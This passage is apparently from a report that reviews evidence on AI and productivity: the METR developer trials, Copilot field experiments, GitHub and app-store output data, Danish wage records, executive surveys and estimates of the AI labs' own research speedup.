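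One company and one writing experiment are limited evidence for a general claim that novices gain most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their result to all occupations and AI systems. The software company had a fairly stable product and thousands of recorded conversations from which the assistant could learn, and many jobs have neither. The ILO, the United Nations labor agency, reviewed newer evidence in *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) and found that workers report saving only a few percent of their working hours.

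The study also can't show what happens to jobs. The researchers estimate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. It might then employ fewer agents, but better service might also lead more customers to ask for help. The researchers had no data on wages or total hiring.

For forecasts of transformative AI, the bigger limitation is that the assistant never worked alone. Agents rejected most of its suggestions, and in 30% to 40% of chats it made none. Nobody recorded how many customers it could have helped without an agent. If a newer system resolved half of all chats by itself and the rest took as long as before, the company would need 50% fewer agent hours, about four times the saving from the assistant. A trial of the same system as an adviser might still show a gain of only 15%, because a person would have to read and approve every reply.

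## The trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

In the customer-support rollout, the best agents gained almost nothing from AI. In early 2025, METR tested AI tools on another group of experts, programmers who knew their own projects extremely well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when these developers could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, this was the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and measured a speedup, but it doesn't trust the new figure because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

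### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one people filled out its first survey, and 16 took part. On average, these 16 had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 changes each. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed real tasks on the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split any that would take more than two hours. The developer then predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a random draw, usually a simulated coin flip, determined whether the developer could use AI on the task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it.

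The developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Each developer worked under both conditions, so the result does not depend on whether the better programmers happened to land in one group.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor in which an AI model can search a project, edit its files and run commands. They mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR provided subscriptions and a live training session. Nearly all the developers (93%) had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

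METR paid developers $150 an hour, with no bonus for each finished task, because a bonus might have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards. Hourly pay gives developers no reason to hurry, whether or not they are using AI. Developers submitted their code to the project as usual, and another contributor typically reviewed it. The developers then reported how long they had spent, including time on changes the reviewer requested.

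### How a 34% gap became 19%

The trial estimates the percentage change in the expected time *T* per task:

*S* = E[*T* | AI allowed] / E[*T* | AI not allowed] − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time, and +100% would mean that it doubled it. The plain averages gave +34%. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Developers had predicted that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. That difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it makes the slowdown look larger than it was.

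Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

*AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the predicted time without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. β compares tasks of the same predicted difficulty with and without AI, and exp(β) − 1 converts it to a percentage, +19%. Simple division makes most of the same adjustment, since the tasks with AI allowed were forecast to take about 9% longer and 1.34 / 1.09 is about 1.23. The regression probably gives a slightly lower figure because it uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks. The developers made their predictions before the coin flip, so adjusting for those predictions should not bias the result.

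The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39% (METR, 2026), but the data come from only 16 developers. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues allowed for the chance that a different set of developers would have given different results. Because the original lower end was only 2%, the wider interval may include zero. The evidence that AI failed to save these developers the time they expected is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

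Other checks changed the estimate little. To check whether developers had misreported their hours, the researchers used screen recordings, which showed a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. The researchers had also filled in an average review time for 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial. When they instead assumed that reviews would have added an hour in one condition and nothing in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. About a quarter of the developers did not slow down.

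### Economists expected the largest gain

METR also asked experts to predict the results before they were known. It described the trial's design and the projects, and offered up to $50, or $100 in about a third of cases, for an accurate prediction.

| Forecast or measurement | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
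| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The economists, mostly academics and doctoral students, forecast almost the same average speedup as the machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. Economists tend to trust field evidence over benchmarks, but the published studies of programmers also pointed to a speedup. The six that Becker and colleagues compare with their own all found gains, from 21% to 65%. None of the six had all four of strong models, real tasks, highly experienced developers and a measure of output fixed in advance. An economist who took those studies at face value would have predicted a substantial gain, wrongly assuming that their results would hold under the conditions of this trial.

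The developers misjudged AI's overall effect, but their predictions were useful for ranking tasks. The time they expected a task to take correlated with the time it took, at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings (33% or more).

This misjudgment is a firmer finding than the slowdown. Even if AI slowed developers by only 2%, the bottom of the interval, their belief that they had saved 20% would be wrong by 22 percentage points. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which may have felt like working faster. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps for benefits other than saving time.

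### Where the extra time went

METR had screen recordings of much of the work. Researchers watched 143 hours of video and labeled what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. After they removed faulty recordings and cases of cheating, 84 hours of video covering 74 tasks remained.

With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for or reading information. They spent a larger share prompting the model, waiting for it, reviewing its output and being idle. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing, cleanup and waiting would take up about 15 of the 119 minutes. Prompting and idle time added to that, and the time saved on coding and reading was too small to make up for the total.

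Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown.

| Their judgment | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; undocumented knowledge that the model lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; doing more than the task required; the order of tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first drafts; below-average skill with AI; waiting for output; not getting the best from the models |
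| Probably did not contribute (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; the measure of time; the statistical method; outdated models |

Using AI was optional, so it should not have hurt developers who could tell when it was slowing them down. Of the five supported causes, optimism explains why they kept using it, and the other four explain why it wasn't helping. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One complained that the model didn't know about an odd case that a particular line of code handled, which would have been very hard to explain to it.

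Familiarity matters because the time a worker can spend on prompting, waiting and checking without losing time overall is proportional to the time the task would take without AI. Suppose the model succeeds 44% of the time. A newcomer who would need two hours for a fix can spend up to 53 minutes on the AI and still save time on average. A maintainer who could do the same fix in 20 minutes can spend less than nine. The acceptance rate applies to individual suggestions rather than whole tasks, so these figures are only illustrative, but they fit the finding that AI slowed developers more on the kinds of tasks they knew best.

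The evidence on individual causes is much weaker than the evidence on the overall result because it depends on small subgroups. Experience with Cursor at first seemed to matter a lot, since the only developer recorded as having used it for more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI. Then a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. Becker and colleagues caution against relying heavily on any single piece of this evidence.

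The researchers write that the slowdown is not evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers or people in other fields, or that later models would fail to speed up developers in the same setting. Their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Why a model could do well on benchmarks and still slow people down

METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it would be expected to complete about half of one-hour software tasks by itself. Many tasks in the trial were about that long, so one would expect the model to be of some use to the developers.

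METR (2025) had the model work alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). That is close to the rate its time horizon implied, so the tasks were not unusually hard.

METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. In METR's later study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the difference may be because those maintainers ignored missing tests in AI-written code, and some could be due to chance, since only four attempts passed in the earlier review.

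Taken literally, one of METR's estimates implies that AI should have helped. Its reviewers thought that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair the model's work, far less than 1.3 hours. But the reviewers had the finished human solution for comparison. A developer in the trial had to read the model's code and work out what was wrong with it without knowing the answer. METR describes the estimates as very rough.

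"An hour" also means different things in the two kinds of evidence. METR (2026) notes, among the time horizon's limitations, that benchmark tasks can be isolated and require no prior knowledge of a project's code. An hour-long task of this kind is one that takes a capable newcomer an hour, while a maintainer drawing on years of knowledge may do much more work in that time. According to AI Engineer (2025), an organizer of developer conferences, Becker also points out that benchmarks for AI agents often involve little coordination with other people.

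These explanations suggest that the benchmark correctly measured what the model could do, but that people were wrong to treat it as a measure of time saved. The gap may not be permanent. METR saw the model make decent but incomplete progress on tests and documentation, and thinks this ability could be improving as fast as the ability to write working code, though from a lower starting point. METR also used a simple harness and held the code to the two projects' unusually high standards, so the gap might be smaller in other settings.

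### The experiments that counted finished tasks

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict METR's result. It analyzed three field experiments with a combined 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. Each company randomly chose which developers got early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next few lines of code.

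| Company | Developers | Experiment | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | Half got Copilot |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 61% got Copilot |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | All got Copilot, in random order |

The researchers measured output by counting pull requests, or proposed code changes. Many developers who got access to the tool didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails in February 2023. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on those who used the tool. If access raised a group's average output by 11%, and 42.5% of the group used the tool while the rest worked as before, the users' output must have risen by about 26%.

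The 26% estimate has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Programmers' output varies so much from week to week that small changes are hard to measure. At Microsoft, developers submitted no pull requests in most weeks, while one person submitted 892 in a single week. According to the abstract of the published version, the results also vary across the three experiments.

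The companies ran the experiments for their own purposes, and two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot. This doesn't undermine the random assignment, but it helps explain why reviewers describe METR's trial as the first independent one.

### How counts and times can disagree

The two results are in different units, but in either unit one is a slowdown and the other is a speedup. If a task takes 19% longer, a developer finishes about 16% fewer tasks in the same hours. If a developer finishes 26% more tasks in the same hours, each one takes about 21% less time.

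Much of the difference may be real. Copilot in 2022 and 2023 was simpler than Cursor and used a weaker model, but it also took less effort to use, because a developer can ignore a suggested line in a second, while a long change by an agent can take many minutes to read. The company developers also included many junior staff, while METR chose people with years of experience on their projects.

The rest of the difference may come from how the studies measured productivity. A count of pull requests can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, though this may have been chance (p = 0.16). Longer code is not necessarily more useful, and METR measured how long developers took to complete tasks they had already described.

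AI can also change which tasks people choose. Suppose a programmer has 20 hours a week and normally finishes eight substantial tasks of two and a half hours each. With AI, a substantial task takes three hours, but a small fix that used to take an hour takes 15 minutes. The programmer now spends the 20 hours on six substantial tasks and eight small fixes. A study that counted finished tasks would correctly report a 75% increase, while a trial that timed the substantial tasks would correctly report a 20% slowdown. If each small fix were worth a quarter of a substantial task, the total value would be the same as before.

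A fixed list of tasks can also hide real gains, since it leaves out work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. Neither measure fully captures productivity, and counts of output across whole firms have the same problem.

### The repeat with late-2025 tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task after a single instruction. The design was the same, but the experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Ten of the developers came from the first trial. The 47 new developers worked on a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

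| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's "speedup of -18%" means that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time to finish their tasks with AI. Both confidence intervals in the repeat study include zero. The change in completion time from +19% in the original study to −18% in the repeat is not a direct comparison, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back.

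*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding up these developers by early 2026, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. Its main worry is that the experiment was missing some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

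Withholding a few tasks from the trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Across all ten, it saves 20%. If the developer withholds the two tasks with the 80% saving, the measured saving will be only 5%.

The tasks developers withheld probably had larger gains from AI than the rest, though perhaps not as large as the developers imagined. Their expectations in the first trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points, so they may have withheld tasks on which AI would have helped little. But in that trial AI did better on the tasks where developers expected more of it, and TFD found the same pattern in the repeat.

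The results are also uncertain because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks they were given. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to define. A developer might give an agent a task and work on something else for half an hour. Counting the whole half hour would overstate the time spent on the task, but counting only the minutes of attention would leave out the time lost in switching between tasks.

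The lower pay probably also kept some people away. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI mattered more. But METR cut the pay at the same time as the tools improved, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

### The end of the no-AI control group

Researchers have had trouble finding people to work without AI since at least 2023. In April of that year, within six months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft cut short an experiment with Copilot because developers in the control group were asking for the tool. After METR's first trial, in which AI slowed most of the participants, one developer said he was unlikely to take part again because he did not want to give up AI on half of his work.

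Researchers can easily find a control group while AI tools are weak and few people care about them. Once the tools are good enough to matter most for forecasts, the people who gain most from them are the least willing to work without them. Their gains are then missing from the sample, so a study's estimates can stay modest while the true effect grows. METR expects this distortion to get worse as models improve.

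METR is considering several alternatives. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the restriction, but they cost more. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would prevent them from holding back individual tasks, but fewer people would agree to take part, and the results would be less precise because each developer would work in only one condition. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent this, but it would bring back the artificial assignments that the first trial was designed to avoid.

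### What people say when METR asks them

METR also lists questionnaires as an alternative. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about gains in speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and in value, meaning how much more useful a person's work has become. The two can differ because people may use AI for tasks that would take a long time by hand but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project doesn't need.

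The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. In one version of the question, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR is skeptical of these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. It examined seven respondents who had put the gain in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. It could see public results of the AI-assisted work for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious.

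The first trial can be used to roughly estimate the size of the exaggeration. Its developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked at about 0.84 times the speed they would have without AI, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, a reported gain of 2 times would really be about 1.3 times. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with better tools, especially on a question about value, but a reported doubling is compatible with a fairly modest real gain.

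The median respondent also claimed to be willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence because an AI model estimated the salary figures and because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit. It suggests that a future survey test these answers by taking away some respondents' access for a month.

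## Firm data on AI and finished output

Time saved with AI benefits an employer only if the worker uses it to get more done, the extra work becomes a product or service, and customers pay for it. The gain can be lost at any of these steps. Workers may leave the saved time idle or spend it on less useful tasks. Finished work may wait for a colleague to review it or for several teams to agree on what to do with it. Customers may not buy the finished product. Trials on individual workers mostly cover only the first step, so researchers have used company records, government registers and surveys of executives to study the later ones.

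### Why a fivefold speedup can become a gain of half

Even if nobody wastes the saved time, speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose coding takes 40 of the 100 hours a programmer needs for a project, and AI makes coding five times faster. The project then takes 68 hours, eight for coding and 60 for everything else, so the programmer works 100 / 68 = 1.47 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, and the programmer would work only 1.67 times as fast.

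Faster coding can also slow down other work. If ten of the 60 hours went to reviewing code, and reviewing the AI's code took twice as long, the project would take 78 hours and the gain would fall to 1.28. If AI took over some of the reviewing, the gain would grow again.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

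The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But the developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in output instead of levels.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, as a multiple |
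|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, no adjustment | 2.09 |
| Each developer before and after adoption, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| The same, adjusted for everything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 |
| Average since adoption, compared only with developers not yet using AI | 1.14 to 1.18 |

Their main estimate is 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated. The estimates in the last row are lower partly because they average in the early months after adoption, when gains were small. He and colleagues also think this method wrongly attributes some of AI's effect in early 2026 to changes over time unrelated to AI. That is plausible, but one of the two estimates behind that row is not statistically significant, and the evidence that AI raised output is much firmer than the evidence that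 it raised output by half.

People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Longer pull requests may not be more valuable. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Adoption raised output by 44% in parts of the company's code created since 2022. In older parts, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, also used old and very large projects. *Vibe Coding* proposes that AI produces gains on new code that shrink or reverse on mature code, which would explain much of the disagreement between studies. The company's newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

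### Who read the extra code

The company merged 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

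These figures imply that the number of pull requests with human comments grew by about 1.7 times, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most pull requests beyond that increase were approved without comment or merged without human review. The company therefore kept review from limiting its output partly by asking people to review less.

This may have been a good decision. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, some of which might take years to appear. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

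The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time. But spending rose about twentyfold while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so each extra pull request cost far more than the early ones.

### From code to released software

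A merged pull request may be far from a product that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task by themselves. Because so many people now use AI privately, some apparent non-users would really be users, so they compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier.

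| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These totals add up separate estimates for the three generations, which come from different groups of developers, so they don't show the change for any one group. They also average each developer's percentage change, which gives someone who went from one commit a week to two as much weight as someone who went from 50 to 100. The least active quarter of developers gained 217% from agents that worked alongside them, compared with 62% for the most active quarter, so total code probably increased by less than 180%.

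Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that their commits were 23% higher six months later. This is much less than the 109% increase for agents that worked alongside developers, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the AI effect.

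The release figure is the least certain. It covers only the small minority of developers who had published releases before adopting AI, and it leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish releases directly. Still, gains were smaller for releasing software than for writing code among both more and less active developers.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. At zero, the inputs would have to be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so 0.25 means that extra code is of limited use without extra human work. If people's effort stays the same and output at one stage is multiplied by *G*, their estimates imply that output at the next stage is multiplied by

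(0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files changed, close to the observed 1.51. Applying the formula four more times predicts 1.09 times as many releases, compared with an observed 1.10. Even if AI wrote unlimited code, output at the next stage would rise by only 59%.

The model's good fit is limited evidence for it, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to match the same data. They call the model highly stylized. It also predicts too little output from the newer agents at intermediate stages, probably because these agents do more than write code. Some, for example, open pull requests themselves. The bottleneck may therefore ease as AI takes over later stages, so 0.25 is not a permanent limit.

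### New apps without more users

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased, while Google's app store recovered slightly from a long decline. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, did not rise in any of the three stores.

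The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did not give people better choices for niche needs. That seems too strong, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, a third more apps would still reach ten ratings. Some of them may suit their few users better than the alternatives.

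The extra apps may be low-quality, or they may be good apps that people haven't found. The data can't show which, and a year is a short time for new apps to find users. The stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers. The data are therefore fairly good evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular consumer apps, but much weaker evidence about software as a whole.

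### Pay and hours in Denmark

For jobs outside software, the best records come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to government records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, such as accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the earnings and recorded hours of chatbot users had changed no more than those of similar non-users. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't change their hiring either.

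This is strong evidence about pay and hours but not about output, because the researchers' data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Some of these tasks exist only because of AI, such as checking a chatbot's work or writing rules for its use. An employer could get more or better work from the same staff with no change in pay or hours.

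The expected effect on earnings was also small. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%, so earnings would have risen by only about 3% even if workers had received the full value of that time in pay. The null result means they did not receive all of it, but they could have received half. It is also weak evidence of what would happen if AI saved people a third of their time.

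### What finance chiefs report

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives, mainly at American companies, between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But the researchers calculated smaller gains from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI: about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

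Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reason is that revenue takes time to catch up. A company might serve customers better this year and win more business next year. The executives expected productivity gains of 3.0% in 2026, and the gains implied by their revenue and employment forecasts also roughly double.

The executives may also be overestimating what AI has done, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The lower figure isn't an independent check, because it also relies on executives' judgment of how much of the change in revenue was due to AI. Competition could create a gap even if all the estimates are accurate. If every firm in an industry uses AI to produce 2% more per worker and then cuts its prices by 2%, revenue per worker stays about the same, so a measure based on revenue misses the benefit to customers.

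Accounting can hide gains too. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls below its true level after a major new technology arrives and later rises above it. For example, a firm with 100 workers might assign five of them to redesign its work around AI. If the other 95 become 4% more productive, the firm sells as much as 98.8 workers used to produce, and its measured productivity falls by 1.2%. If accountants counted the redesign as an investment, as they would a new building, and valued it at the five workers' time, measured productivity would rise by 3.8%. Later, when the redesign raises output, the accounts will include the extra output but not the investment that produced it.

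The Danish workers' new tasks and the accompanying spending on tools and training fit the start of a J-curve. But the figures would also be weak if AI had little effect, and Syverson says earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for more than a decade. The J-curve is therefore a reason not to treat weak figures as proof of failure, but it isn't evidence that large gains are coming.

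National statistics are also inconclusive. American labor productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s, but the faster growth began while AI investment was still small. Productivity growth has risen somewhat more in industries that use more AI, though Syverson finds that chance could explain the pattern.

### The AI laboratories as firms

AI laboratories are useful test cases because their staff use the newest models, sometimes before the public can. But they also sell those models and choose which internal figures to publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from this figure how much more research each person was producing.

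He started with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, in this case code and everything else a researcher does. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and the amount of code has been multiplied by *M* while the other input has stayed the same, research output has been multiplied by

*U* = *M*^β

With β = 0.5 and *M* = 8, *U* is about 2.8, which is much higher than the bottleneck calculation allows. That calculation assumes that coding took half the time and each project needed a fixed amount of code, so even infinitely fast coding could only double output. Under those assumptions, the amount of code could also only double, but Anthropic's rose eightfold. Kwa infers that the extra code was worth writing, since researchers chose to spend time on it.

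The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so he also tried others.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup needed to explain 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The result barely changes, but all the rows assume that a line of code is as valuable as before and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Kwa also estimates a range of 2.33 to 2.66 for a version in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code. His central estimate is about 2.5.

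Kwa's estimate of the gain could fall further if AI writes wordier code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this figure is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, Kwa's range would fall to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the gain well below two, but he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

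The GitHub data give a reason to side with the skeptics. Lines of code rose 17.3-fold, so if those developers had also spent half their time coding, Kwa's formula would imply about 4.2 times as much output. Releases rose only 1.3-fold. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a release can contain more than it used to and Anthropic's figure counts only merged code. But it shows that people can write much more code without producing nearly as much finished work as the formula predicts.

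Anthropic's own assessment was more cautious. In April 2026 it wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa argues that this is compatible with his estimate because progress also depends on computing power. He cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress depends on labor raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output would make progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain.

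The dates narrow the gap further, because Anthropic made its statement before most of the quarter with the eightfold figure. In the first quarter of 2026, the company merged 5.8 times as much code per person, which the same two formulas convert to a 2.4-fold gain for researchers and a 1.6-fold gain in the pace of progress. Anthropic hasn't published how it reached its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether it would accept these numbers. Its employees gave a much higher figure in a March survey, in which the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI.

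OpenAI's data on real research tasks, which Naam uses to criticize METR's chart, also allow a rough estimate of the gain in output. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If they did that share of all research work without taking any human time, and people did the rest at their old speed, research output would be 1.85 times as high. The same calculation gives 1.3 for March, when the success rate was half as high.

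Those figures are too high in one way, since someone has to write the instructions and check the results, and agents probably succeed less often on longer projects. They may be too low in another, because a failed attempt can still save a researcher some time. Success rates also varied widely between kinds of task, so if a project needs several kinds, the ones agents do badly will slow it down.

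## How far field studies lag behind the newest models

OpenAI could report its agents' October success rates quickly because it owned both the agents and the records. Economists who study AI at work usually have to persuade an employer or recruit participants first. By the time people read the results, AI companies have often released much better models. The model vintage lag is the gap between the model a study tested and the best model available when someone reads the study.

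### Where the time goes

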